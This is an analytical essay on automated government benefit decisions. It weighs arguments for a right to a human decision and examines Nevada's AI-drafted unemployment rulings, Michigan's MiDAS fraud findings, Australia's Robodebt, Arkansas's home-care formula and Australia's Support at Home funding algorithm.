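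Perhaps the way the state acts matters regardless of the outcome, for example because the state should always act for reasons. Huq observes that it often gives none, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that a system's designers had reasons for choosing its goals and data, so the reasoning took place earlier. These replies are weaker for benefits than for most of what governments do, because the law already requires an agency to tell people why it is cutting their food aid. A designer's reasons for including a medical test also don't explain why the agency disbelieved a claimant's doctor.

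Another version of the argument is that the state should treat people as individuals, not as statistics. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to show when this matters. A laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, knows only those odds, while a friend who walks past sees that the screen is blue. If it were another colour, the friend would notice, but the owner would still believe it was blue. A fraud score is like the owner's belief. If nine in ten claimants with a certain pattern have cheated, the honest tenth get the same high score.

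Huq concludes that this difference matters when the state blames someone for a past act, but not when it makes a prediction. He also notes that a machine can use evidence about an individual and that a human can rely on statistics. The example therefore supports a rule that neither officials nor software should find anyone guilty of benefit fraud on statistics alone.

The remaining ground concerns society as a whole. Human decision-makers slow the state down, which can restrain it but also delays benefit payments. They may also keep people from trusting machines too much, limit the power of whoever holds the most data, and let the law adapt to new situations. Huq takes these concerns seriously but thinks audits and other institutional checks would address them better than a right that individuals have to enforce on their own.

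Huq thinks machines are unsuitable for some decisions, namely those with too little data, no clear result to predict, or an ethical element. Benefit law raises many ethical questions, such as whether a worker had a good enough reason to leave a job. On these questions, his view is fairly close to Solove and Matsumi's.

### A right to a better decision

Huq tentatively suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. The tool would have to meet common industry standards of performance and could not rely on flawed training data. He leaves the exact requirements of due process, privacy and equality for later work. The proposal would help people who face a badly built system. It would do less for someone wrongly refused by a good system, because Huq would ask whether the system was flawed, not whether it made a mistake in her case.

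In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that people should want whichever decision is better. If machines do better on the measures that matter, he argues, a right to a human decision is a right to a worse one. He thinks people may one day demand machine decisions. As evidence that people can like automated justice, he cites eBay's automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers, whose users are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. The comparison is limited because an unhappy eBay customer can shop elsewhere, while a benefit claimant cannot apply to another government.

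Orly Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further and argues that governments sometimes have a duty to automate. She wants people to have a right to demand AI where it outperforms humans, and she would sometimes prohibit human intervention. She points out that aviation rules allow planes to fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if they are on autopilot, so pilots must give up control when the risk is higher. She complains that lawmakers judge AI against perfection when they should compare it with the people it would replace. She would compare them on performance, access, how easily people can understand decisions and trace failures, the prospects for improvement, and legal liability.

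It would be hard to prove that software outperforms officials at refusing claims. An altimeter shows whether an autopilot is holding its height, but an agency has no comparable way to measure how many of the people it refused were eligible, especially when many of them never appeal. Lobel's case is more convincing for favourable decisions. She cites Colleen Chien's argument for clearing eligible people's criminal records automatically, without requiring them to apply. Similarly, an agency that already knows a family qualifies for food aid could start paying, and making the family wait for an official's approval would be hard to defend.

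### Three test cases

Suppose software decides food-aid claims correctly 98% of the time, and each refusal letter lists the wages counted, their source and which document would change the result. In the next county, an official with sixty files to finish decides correctly 85% of the time and writes only "not eligible". Most claimants would be better off with the software, which also gives them more of the consideration and explanation that the state supposedly owes them.

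A defender of the argument could reply that the official is failing in a duty and that the county should hire more staff. That is reasonable, but requiring a human decision does not by itself produce a good one. Even formal hearings before trained judges can be erratic. A 2011 study of the fifteen busiest judges hearing disability appeals in one Social Security office found that the share of claims they granted ranged from under 10% to over 90%. Unless their cases differed enormously, a claimant's prospects depended heavily on which judge she got. The hurried official still has one advantage over the software, because a supervisor can demand an explanation and discipline the official for not having one.

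Suppose an official must refuse food aid to every household above an income limit, and a family is $5 over it. The official can check whether the figure is right, but if it is, the official must refuse the family, even if sympathetic. The legal scholars Re and Solow-Niederman distinguish "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgement, from "codified justice", which applies fixed rules. Applying the income limit is codified justice whether a human or a machine does it, so a human decision-maker adds little except a check on the facts.

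Even rule-bound decisions raise an issue of principle. Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI to encourage a shift towards codified justice, and Pasquale warns that governments can simplify a legal process to make it easier to automate. An agency could replace the question "does this woman need help at night?" with a points score, and then say that its software only follows the rules. Whoever makes that change removes judgement from the decision and should have to defend doing so.

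Finally, software can grant a state pension when a person reaches the right age and has paid enough contributions. The pension is a life-sustaining benefit, since many pensioners depend on it for food and heating, yet few people would object that no official considered the decision. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), Pasquale has since accepted that machines may decide cases that are both simple and low-stakes if people can appeal to a person. This exception is too narrow to explain why the automatic pension seems acceptable, because the decision is simple but its stakes are high.

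A better explanation is that a claimant who gets everything she is entitled to has nothing to complain about. The first premise is too broad, because a decision is grave only if it could refuse, reduce or end the benefit. A pension that starts automatically but at too low a rate is a partial refusal, and the pensioner may not realise it.

### Nevada's drafted rulings

A state can also keep an official in charge and let software write the reasons. In Nevada, a state employee called a referee hears appeals from people who were denied unemployment benefits or lost another decision about them. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation had too few staff to decide these appeals on time, according to its *Transforming Public Service* (2025). Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) reports that the department began working with Google in September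 2023. The referee holds the hearing on Zoom, and the software compares a transcript with earlier cases and the relevant law before recommending a decision.

The software also drafts the ruling, which the referee must approve, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. In tests it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed information in the documents, though the department's director says staff have fixed both problems. The $2.6 million contract requires the software's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. At that rate, a referee who approved every draft would get about one appeal in ten wrong. The state has since introduced the tool, and an opinion column, The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, complains that claimants cannot opt out and may not know it is involved.

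The department says the software takes five minutes to produce a ruling and human review adds 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35. Without the software, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The software therefore saves little or no time on the simplest cases if the referee reviews the draft properly. It could save hours on a complicated case, but a quick review is also most likely to miss something in such a case.

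Pasquale asks whether the reasons in such a ruling count if no person did the reasoning. Judges have long relied on clerks to draft their opinions, but he rejects the comparison between a clerk and the software. A clerk, he says, applies the law to a world the clerk has lived in, while a language model merely predicts the next word. A model that works this way may still apply law to facts well or badly, and a state can test which.

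His other reply is more persuasive. Some laws require the official to consider the case personally, so even an excellent clerk may not do the official's thinking. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister had to consider what people had said about a proposed development on land that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred, but he relied on a summary. Justice Burchett wrote that the minister had to "apply his own mind" to the material. Staff could help him find the facts and arguments but could not weigh them for him. American law emphasizes whether an agency explains its decision more than whether an official personally considered it, so a Nevada claimant could find it harder to win on this point.

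Reasons drafted by software can still tell a claimant what the ruling was based on. If it says she quit her job without good cause because her employer had already offered to fix the broken heating, she knows what to dispute, whoever wrote the sentence. But reasons are also supposed to show that somebody weighed her case, and a draft can't show that. If the referee decides after hearing her and then uses the software to write up the decision, the reasons serve both purposes. An identical ruling could come from a referee who had no firm view until the draft arrived and signed it because it sounded right. She would then have an explanation, but nobody would have judged her case.

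The distinction matters in Nevada. Experts quoted by Pasquale warn that a court reviewing one of these rulings cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. Courts presumably defer because the referee heard the evidence and thought about it. If the referee only skimmed a draft, the court may be deferring to an account of the facts that no person worked out.

### What people consider fair

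Lat writes in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* that some research has found people see human judges as fairer than AI judges, a difference known as the human-AI fairness gap. Lobel reports experiments in which patients gave up better health care to have a human make the decision. Huq cites research in which some people thought it unfair for an algorithm to decide anything important from past data. Others worried about arbitrary results and the indignity of being reduced to a number, complaints people also make about human bureaucracies.

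People may prefer decisions that combine an official's judgment with a machine's prediction to decisions made by either alone. In an experiment with short scenarios about policing, school admissions and refugee placement, people rated decisions fairest when an official was heavily involved and used a machine's prediction, and least fair when the machine decided alone. Their beliefs about which procedure was more accurate explained part of the difference. If people care largely about accuracy, good evidence that a machine makes fewer mistakes could narrow the gap.

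These findings only weakly support the argument from principle. People reading a scenario are not waiting for a food payment, and they probably imagine a conscientious official who reads the file. They might rate an overworked official differently. People can also perceive an unfair procedure as fair. Perceptions still matter, however. Huq notes research linking the chance to be heard by an official with greater willingness to obey the law, although other scholars have challenged that research. An agency could provide that chance by having an official listen to the claimant, even if software made the final decision.

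### The version that survives

The original argument covers too many decisions, since it would forbid an automatic pension. It also underestimates machines, which can give clear reasons and take account of unusual facts, and overestimates officials, who often do neither. A narrower version avoids these problems:

1. Refusing, reducing or ending a life-sustaining benefit is grave.
2. If such a decision depends on a judgement that the law leaves open, someone with public authority should make that judgement after considering the claimant's own case, and should answer for it.
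3. Software can inform the judgement, but it cannot hold that authority or answer for how it uses it.
4. A person should therefore consider the case, and be free to decide differently, before the decision takes effect.

An agency might object that its director can decide in general what counts as a good reason to leave a job, have software apply that policy, and answer for the results. If the director can state the policy precisely enough for claimants to read and dispute, the agency has turned an open judgement into a rule, and the narrower argument no longer applies. But if the director cannot state it, and the software uses a standard derived from thousands of old rulings, then no official has made the judgement, and the director would be answering for a standard that nobody chose.

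This version of the argument requires more than an official's signature. It gives lawmakers a reason to require human judgement, which they still have to weigh against the harm caused by delay. It doesn't establish that an official will be more accurate than the software, or that a hungry claimant should have to wait for an official's decision.

The family that is $5 over the income limit needs the income figure to be right and a quick way to correct it if it is wrong. The argument does not require an official to decide their case, and whether a person or a machine checks the figure should depend on which finds more of the mistakes. A Nevada worker who quit because her workplace had no heating has a stronger claim to a human decision, because her case depends on whether her reason was good enough under the law. The referee should decide that before reading the draft.

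## What happened when automated refusals and debts went unchecked

Even someone who rejects the argument from principle might want an official involved for a practical reason. An error in a program harms everyone it covers, perhaps for years, while a caseworker who misreads the same rule harms only the people on her own list. Each claimant harmed by the program may also think the problem is theirs alone. If a person had to consider every case before a refusal or a debt took effect, somebody would surely notice that the results made no sense.

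This argument from error claims that software repeats its mistakes and that a person would have stopped them. The first claim is plainly true, but the second is less clear, because an official who has to apply the same rule as the software will reach the same wrong answer, only more slowly. Repetition also has one advantage. Stewart (2026) points out in *Beyond Explanation* that identical decisions across thousands of cases create a pattern that outsiders can verify, which individual human decisions do not.

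People in this debate often cite Michigan's unemployment fraud software, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Arkansas formula for home-care hours. In each case, the government removed a step that staff used to carry out. Restoring that step would have helped only if staff could have overridden the rule in the code.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Claimants whom the agency had overpaid had to repay the money. Those found to have committed fraud by lying to get it also owed a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, which could make a manageable debt ruinous.

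Five claimants later sued over the system, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020). MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what claimants had reported. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. MiDAS recorded anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, as having committed fraud. It did the same to anyone who chose certain answers, even if they also indicated that they had not meant to give false information. The program could not determine whether a person had intended to mislead the agency, although intent was what separated fraud from a mistake.

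MiDAS also created some of the disagreements itself. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in an earlier opinion that the system spread a claimant's total income for a quarter over every week, including weeks in which the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing. One of the five claimants, Khadija Cole, received a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. The agency demanded $362 for each week, or $4,706, plus a penalty of $18,824. Cole admitted fraud in a settlement during her later bankruptcy, so her case doesn't prove the accusation was false, but the court saw evidence that income spreading had triggered it.

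Before MiDAS, examiners decided whether a claimant had committed fraud, and the questionnaires allowed handwritten answers. CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, complained that staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too punitive, and it urged the agency to change that culture. But CSG proposed that the software only recommend a decision, which an examiner would then review, although an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. The agency instead let MiDAS issue findings without any review, usually at night.

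Published figures for the number of people MiDAS accused vary. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) put it at about 40,000. The most complete count, 49,910 people, came three months later in the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), after it had finished checking the cases. The agency re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed 43,928 of them, or about 70%, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an initial review, before the agency had checked the rest.

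A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. In most of the reversed cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency found that people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers never did. The 70% figure is therefore the share of accusations that the agency could not support, which is still damning because each accusation carried a large penalty.

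The review also allows a rough comparison between cases with and without a person:

| | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Cases that involved an investigator had roughly half the error rate of those that didn't, but cases weren't assigned at random, and the ones sent to investigators may have had stronger evidence from the start. Many findings were still false even when an investigator was involved. When the agency was about halfway through reviewing the cases with staff involvement, 72% of the reversals were ones in which investigators had followed its own faulty method of averaging wages over a quarter, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed.

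According to the court record, staff who made fraud findings used the same decision rules as the software, MiDAS. The agency called these rules logic trees. An examiner opened a case against Patti Jo Cahoo in 2014, after she had stopped claiming benefits, and the agency sent a questionnaire to an online account that she says she had no reason to check. A year later the agency recorded fraud because she had not replied, and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. Two of the MiDAS contractors argued that human examiners had decided cases like hers. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan said this missed the point, because the logic trees compelled a finding of fraud no matter who applied them.

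An examiner bound by those rules would therefore have caught very few mistakes, but would probably have caught many if free to ask why someone had not replied and required to find evidence of intent.

One of the agency's lawyers, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees and that nobody had listened. The director switched off automated fraud findings in August 2015 after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The following month, the U.S. Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system may not make fraud findings. A state audit found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that claimants appealed, as reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). These lost appeals were evidence of a serious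 problem, but the agency took nearly two years to act.

Compensation took even longer, with the state settling the claimants' class action in October 2022 after seven years of litigation, three months after the Michigan Supreme Court allowed them to seek money from the state (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022). In a separate suit against the officials responsible, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals court held that two supervisors were immune, partly because the four claimants remaining of the original five had not lost any ongoing payments. MiDAS had accused them after their benefits ended, so the protections of *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which concerns stopping welfare that someone is still receiving, did not clearly apply. A human-in-the-loop requirement that covered only refusals, cuts and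 terminations would similarly miss a debt that takes a person's tax refund two years later.

Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. Because of the word "solely", the ban might well have allowed the 22,589 findings that went to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those.

### Robodebt

Australia made nearly the same mistake on a much larger scale. It pays income support every fortnight, based on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Recipients report their own earnings, and the Department of Human Services had for years compared these reports with tax records. Compliance officers used to review about 20,000 mismatches a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They seldom averaged a person's income, and usually did so only with that person's agreement, according to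 passages from the official inquiry quoted by LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

From 2015 the department automated the process. It wanted to begin as many cases in a week as it had previously handled in a year, according to ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software divided the tax office's figure for a person's annual income evenly among the fortnights of the year, then compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove they had not under-reported. If they could not, or did not answer, it demanded money.

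A simplified example shows how this creates a false debt. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight. A student works full time for half the year, earning A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then stops work, returns to her course and claims the benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings. She is entitled to the full A$500 each fortnight.

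She earned A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software applies that average to every fortnight in which she claimed. At that income, her benefit should have fallen by half of A$900, or A$450, to A$50. She therefore appears to have been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, and the department demands A$5,850 that she does not owe.

A second claimant might earn the same A$2,000 a fortnight while claiming, hide it, and have no income or benefit for the rest of the year.

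| | Student who stopped work before claiming | Claimant who hid his wages |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income in the tax record | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Average per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Debt calculated by averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| Amount really owed | A$0 | A$6,500 |

The annual total is the same for both claimants, so no calculation based on it alone can distinguish them. If the department relies on averaging, it wrongly accuses the honest student and fails to recover the A$650 the other claimant owes. Telling them apart requires payslips, which the department had stopped obtaining. It made recipients do this instead, and some had to account for jobs they had left five years earlier.

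Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, and a further settlement in 2025 brought the cost to A$2.4 billion. Every debt based only on averaged income was legally wrong, because the legislation required income for the actual fortnight, which an average could not prove. The government cancelled the debts without working out what each person owed, so it is unknown how many of the 526,000 had reported their earnings correctly.

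An official told to apply averaging would have produced the same false debts. The scheme even had a manual stage, which Services Australia, the agency that now runs these payments, lists as the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process". A compliance officer using the old method would have caught many of the errors by asking employers for pay records, but no office could have done that for hundreds of thousands of people without many more staff. If the government had kept the human step, it would probably have raised far fewer debts, which may be the most realistic way an official would have prevented the harm.

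The scheme continued even though lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which set the policy, had doubted in 2014 that averaging was lawful. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. Public criticism was loud by the end of 2016, and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The department stopped only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that it was not.

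The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one senior official had deliberately misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal, and that another had deliberately misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people. People at every level of Robodebt could have stopped it, and some of them hid the problem. A junior reviewer who doubted the method would have had to challenge a department that was defending it to ministers.

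### The Royal Commission's recommendations

The official inquiry into Robodebt reported in July 2023. It described the automation, "removing the human element", as a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But none of its 57 recommendations was to put a person back into each decision (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

Two of the recommendations deal directly with automated decisions. The first is that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Under this framework, people would have a clear route to a review, departments would explain in plain language where they use automated decisions and how these work, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The second is for a body to monitor and audit the systems for technical soundness, fairness and ease of use.

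Many of the other recommendations concern the people who work with the software or are affected by it. New budget proposals should state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on this. Frontline staff should have a way to report problems, and managers should respond. Vulnerable people should have more face-to-face help. The agency should generally not pursue a debt while the person is disputing it. This last measure would have protected many Robodebt victims even if no official had checked their debts beforehand, but it doesn't help people who never learn that they can dispute a debt.

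The Australian Government accepted 56 of the 57 recommendations, some of them only in principle. Carney argues that the reforms since then have restored adequate ways for individuals to get wrong decisions corrected but have neglected measures to prevent system-wide harm. That criticism is also relevant to human review, because a reviewer corrects one debt at a time and Robodebt's central mistake was in the rule that produced all of them.

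### Home care in Arkansas

The Arkansas case gives more support to human judgement. Before 2016, a nurse visited each disabled or elderly person in the state's home-care programme and used professional judgement to set their weekly hours. After that, nurses still visited but no longer set the hours. They asked a long list of questions, and software used some of the answers to place the person in a group with a fixed number of hours. A nurse who thought the result was too low could not increase the hours. Australia has since adopted a similar arrangement for aged care.

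Arkansas's formula cut Tammy Dobbs's help from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help getting out of bed, was one of thousands who lost hours. It took a lawsuit to reveal how the formula worked. The claimants' lawyers learned that the software had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which mostly lowered the hours of the people affected. A state court eventually blocked the formula because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice before adopting it.

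There is no error rate comparable to Michigan's for the formula that set care hours. Calculating one would require knowing how many hours each person should have received, and the nurses' earlier decisions are an uncertain standard. The state defended the formula by saying that nurses had treated similar people differently and that a formula would be more consistent. Consistency is a reasonable aim. If one nurse gave 40 hours and another gave 56 to people with the same needs, the formula may have corrected some unfair differences while creating others.

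Still, the two faults in Arkansas call for different remedies. The coding mistake departed from the formula, and a nurse might have caught it if she had seen the result and known what it should have been. The other fault was in the formula itself, which ignored facts about people's lives that any visitor to the house could see. A nurse would have helped with that only if she could override the formula. Unlike a Michigan examiner looking at an unanswered questionnaire, she already had the evidence in front of her and had been making these decisions for years.

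### Rules that change when somebody codes them

The cerebral palsy error illustrates a problem that the American law professor Danielle Citron described in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Programmers who translate a statute into code may misunderstand it, simplify it or fill a gap with a guess, and their code becomes the rule in practice even though no legislature approved it. Her main example is a benefits system that Colorado introduced in 2004. Programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One of them denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in the law.

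A caseworker who knows the written policy can catch this sort of mistake, because the policy is sound and the code departs from it. But in an office that has relied on the software for ten years, few people may still know the policy well enough to work out the correct answer themselves.

MiDAS and Robodebt also departed from the law. Michigan's code treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of intent, and Australia's used average earnings instead of actual fortnightly earnings. Both rules came from the agencies rather than from programmers' mistakes. Witnesses in the Michigan case testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees, and in Australia the department designed the averaging and kept it after lawyers had questioned it. Managers who choose the wrong rule for software will usually tell their staff to follow it too, so someone outside the chain of command, such as a court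 or an auditor, is better placed to object.

Outsiders need to see the rule before they can challenge it. Stewart's study of 168 legal disputes over algorithms found that people who obtained some evidence of how the system worked won 101 of the 109 cases that had ended, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart cautions that the evidence may not explain the wins, because stronger cases may be more likely to reach the point where people obtain it.

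### How often officials get it wrong

Judging the argument fairly also requires knowing how well officials do without such systems. Ho and colleagues report that states mishandled 45% of denials in SNAP, the food aid program, in 2023. That is close to the 44% of Michigan fraud findings that the agency reversed after an investigator had been involved.

The two figures are similar mostly by coincidence, because the SNAP figure also includes refusals that were correct but had procedural faults, while Michigan's excludes everyone who appealed. Caseworkers in modern SNAP offices also rely on software for the arithmetic, so the SNAP baseline is not purely human.

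In the year to September 2016, after the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had stopped automated fraud findings, judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency decisions that came before them. People who appeal tend to have better cases than people who don't, and the agency notes that hearings often bring out facts it had never received. Even so, the agency had trouble getting decisions right when its staff were in charge.

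The harm done by wrongful refusals depends on whether they repeat, as well as on how many there are. Suppose 100 caseworkers each wrongly refuse one eligible applicant in ten, more or less at random, and a program wrongly refuses the same share because it misreads a rule. A family refused by a caseworker can apply again and has a nine in ten chance of success with a different one, but a family refused by the program will get the same answer every time. However, a single correction to the program would help all of those families at once, while the 100 caseworkers would need training and some would go on making mistakes.

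Automation therefore makes it more important to discover errors quickly. MiDAS made automated fraud findings for nearly two years, and Robodebt lasted more than four. Monthly checks on a random sample of cases, by someone who had to obtain the actual wage records, could have exposed both within weeks. In such checks, a person examines the rule without having to delay every decision.

### Old rule systems and newer AI

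All three systems followed fixed rules that a person could have applied by hand. The judge in the Michigan case said MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". We therefore can't use MiDAS's error rate to estimate how often a current language model would misjudge a claim. Such a model might well detect a letter in the Australian student's file showing that her job had ended in June, which Robodebt's averaging ignored. It could have sent her a query about the gap before anyone sent a demand.

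A language model might also misread the letter. It can treat two similar files differently, so its mistakes may form less of a pattern than a faulty formula's, which would make them harder for a lawyer or auditor to trace to a cause. These three cases cannot show whether an official reading the same file would notice such a mistake. Answering that would require experiments on reviewers.

Managers' decisions about how to use the software are more relevant to newer systems. Michigan treated people who didn't respond as guilty, and it posted accusations to accounts that people had stopped using. Australia made recipients disprove debts that it had no evidence for. An agency could give the same instructions to a far better model, which would carry them out more reliably.

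## Aged-care assessments in Australia, where the assessor cannot change the result

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set the amount of funding in Support at Home, an Australian national programme that pays for services such as physiotherapy, cleaning and gardening so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. A trained assessor still interviews each applicant and an official still signs the decision, but neither can change the amount. Arkansas made a similar change when it took away its nurses' power to set home-care hours but kept sending them to people's homes.

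### From an interview to a funding level

The assessor works through a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). It includes 11 established clinical tests of areas such as mobility, memory and depression, which assessors use when they seem relevant. Completing the questionnaire can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, an account of a Senate hearing in April 2026. About 24% of assessments take place by phone.

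The algorithm then works in three steps, according to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law. The first step is based on what the person can do, and the second on how well their existing help meets their needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make one person's situation more complicated than that of someone with similar abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two steps, but they do not include the regression equations used in the third, which are formulas fitted to data from earlier cases.

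The algorithm can classify a person as ineligible for ongoing home support or place them at one of eight Support at Home levels. Funding for these levels ranges from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An error of one level raises or lowers a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. A second algorithm gives the person a priority category, which affects how long they wait for the money.

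Assessors can also type notes, but the algorithm does not use them. Suppose a woman relies on her daughter for all her meals, and the daughter is about to move overseas. If none of the scored questions covers the move, the assessor can describe it in the notes and account for it in the support plan, but it will not affect the woman's funding.

### How assessors lost the override

Assessors could override the algorithm during a small trial in 2022, in which actors played older people. A national trial in 2023 collected 22,002 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry, which reviewed the data for the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, said its opinion depended partly on the possibility that a human would still make the final funding decision. It had not examined whether the system would work well enough without that person. It also advised that such a system should normally run for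 a period before it determines anyone's funding.

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that, under early guidance, assessors would have been able to override the algorithm. The department withdrew the override in an updated manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began. Assessors could still depart from the algorithm to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care, but they could not move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. In prepared answers for assessment organisations, the department also ruled out an exception for First Nations people.

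Officials told the April hearing that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. If so, more than a year passed before the change appeared in the assessors' manual. According to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026), it also emerged in the Senate that nobody had trialled the algorithm in its final form, and that the department had not consulted providers or consumer advocates before the override was removed.

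### What the official who signs can decide

An official called an assessment delegate makes the legal decision. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the point of a delegate was if the delegate could not override the tool. Julia Atkinson, a senior official in the department, replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the questionnaire properly. In her account, the human decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately describe the person.

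Assessors have a real responsibility, because one who notices bruises, asks about falls and records them may change the result. But once the answers are right, the assessor has no further influence. After the department answered press criticism by stressing how much the tool relies on assessors' input, the independent MP Monique Ryan said that the input might be right and the output still "entirely wrong", as The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports.

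The funding decision would probably count as solely automated under the test used by Britain's data protection regulator, even after a three-hour interview with a professional. The older person would have little reason to suspect this after such a long interview.

The arrangement also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad decision. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* warns that it becomes hard to say who decided that a particular person should get less support this year than last. The assessor can answer for the questionnaire, the delegate for checking it, and ministers for adopting the algorithm, but none of them has judged that level 3 is enough for this applicant.

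### Consistency and its limits

The government's main reason for the change is consistency. Greg Pugh, another senior official, told the hearing that the old system gave assessors so much discretion that people with similar needs received very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20 to 25% of packages at level four, then the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Differences in people's health could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. Money is limited, so a generous assessor in one place can leave less for people elsewhere.

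Pugh also argued that some people had received more than they needed, pointing to A$4 billion left unspent in the old packages. The Aged Care Minister, Sam Rae, has described that money as incorrectly allocated. This evidence is weaker, because people who could not find anyone to provide the care may have left part of that sum unspent. Rae himself blamed limited provider capacity when critics attacked a A$1.4 billion underspend in the last financial year, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

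The algorithm gives the same level to any two people with the same answers, but two assessors may still record different answers for the same person, so some of the old inconsistency probably remains. The algorithm can also be consistently wrong, for example by underestimating the help that people with dementia need.

To design the tool, specialists estimated from the answers how much support a person would need, and specialists can disagree. According to experts writing in the Hindustan Times, there is no public evidence that anyone followed people over time to see which level of care kept them well. The 11 clinical tests that the tool combines also have their own error rates, which can compound. The government therefore has good evidence that its assessors disagreed with one another, but much less evidence that the algorithm is right more often than they were.

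### Waiting times and deaths in the queue

People often defend automation by arguing that human decisions take too long. Older Australians did have long waits before the change. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and that the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. After the assessment, many people wait again for a package. The Parliament of Australia's *Aged care service delivery* reports that a Senate committee counted more than 200,000 people in the two queues combined in 2025.

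Removing the override probably saved very little staff time, because staff still do the slower work. Assessors conduct the interview and write a support plan, and delegates check the answers. Overriding a result would mainly have required choosing a different level and giving a reason, and it could have corrected a mistake.

The wider changeover also created extra work, because assessors had to restart many assessments that were in progress on 1 November, including some that needed only a delegate's decision (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *My Aged Care assessor portal user guide 6 completing an assessment*, 2026).

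If assessors used to award too much, the change could still have shortened the second queue, because lower awards would let the same budget cover more people. But a shortage of money does not seem to have held care back last year, when the government underspent by A$1.4 billion. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were still waiting for their approved level of help. Rae attributes the underspend to providers' limited capacity, whereas the industry body Ageing Australia says providers could have served another 30,000 people. On either account, stopping assessors from raising a funding level would not have brought care sooner.

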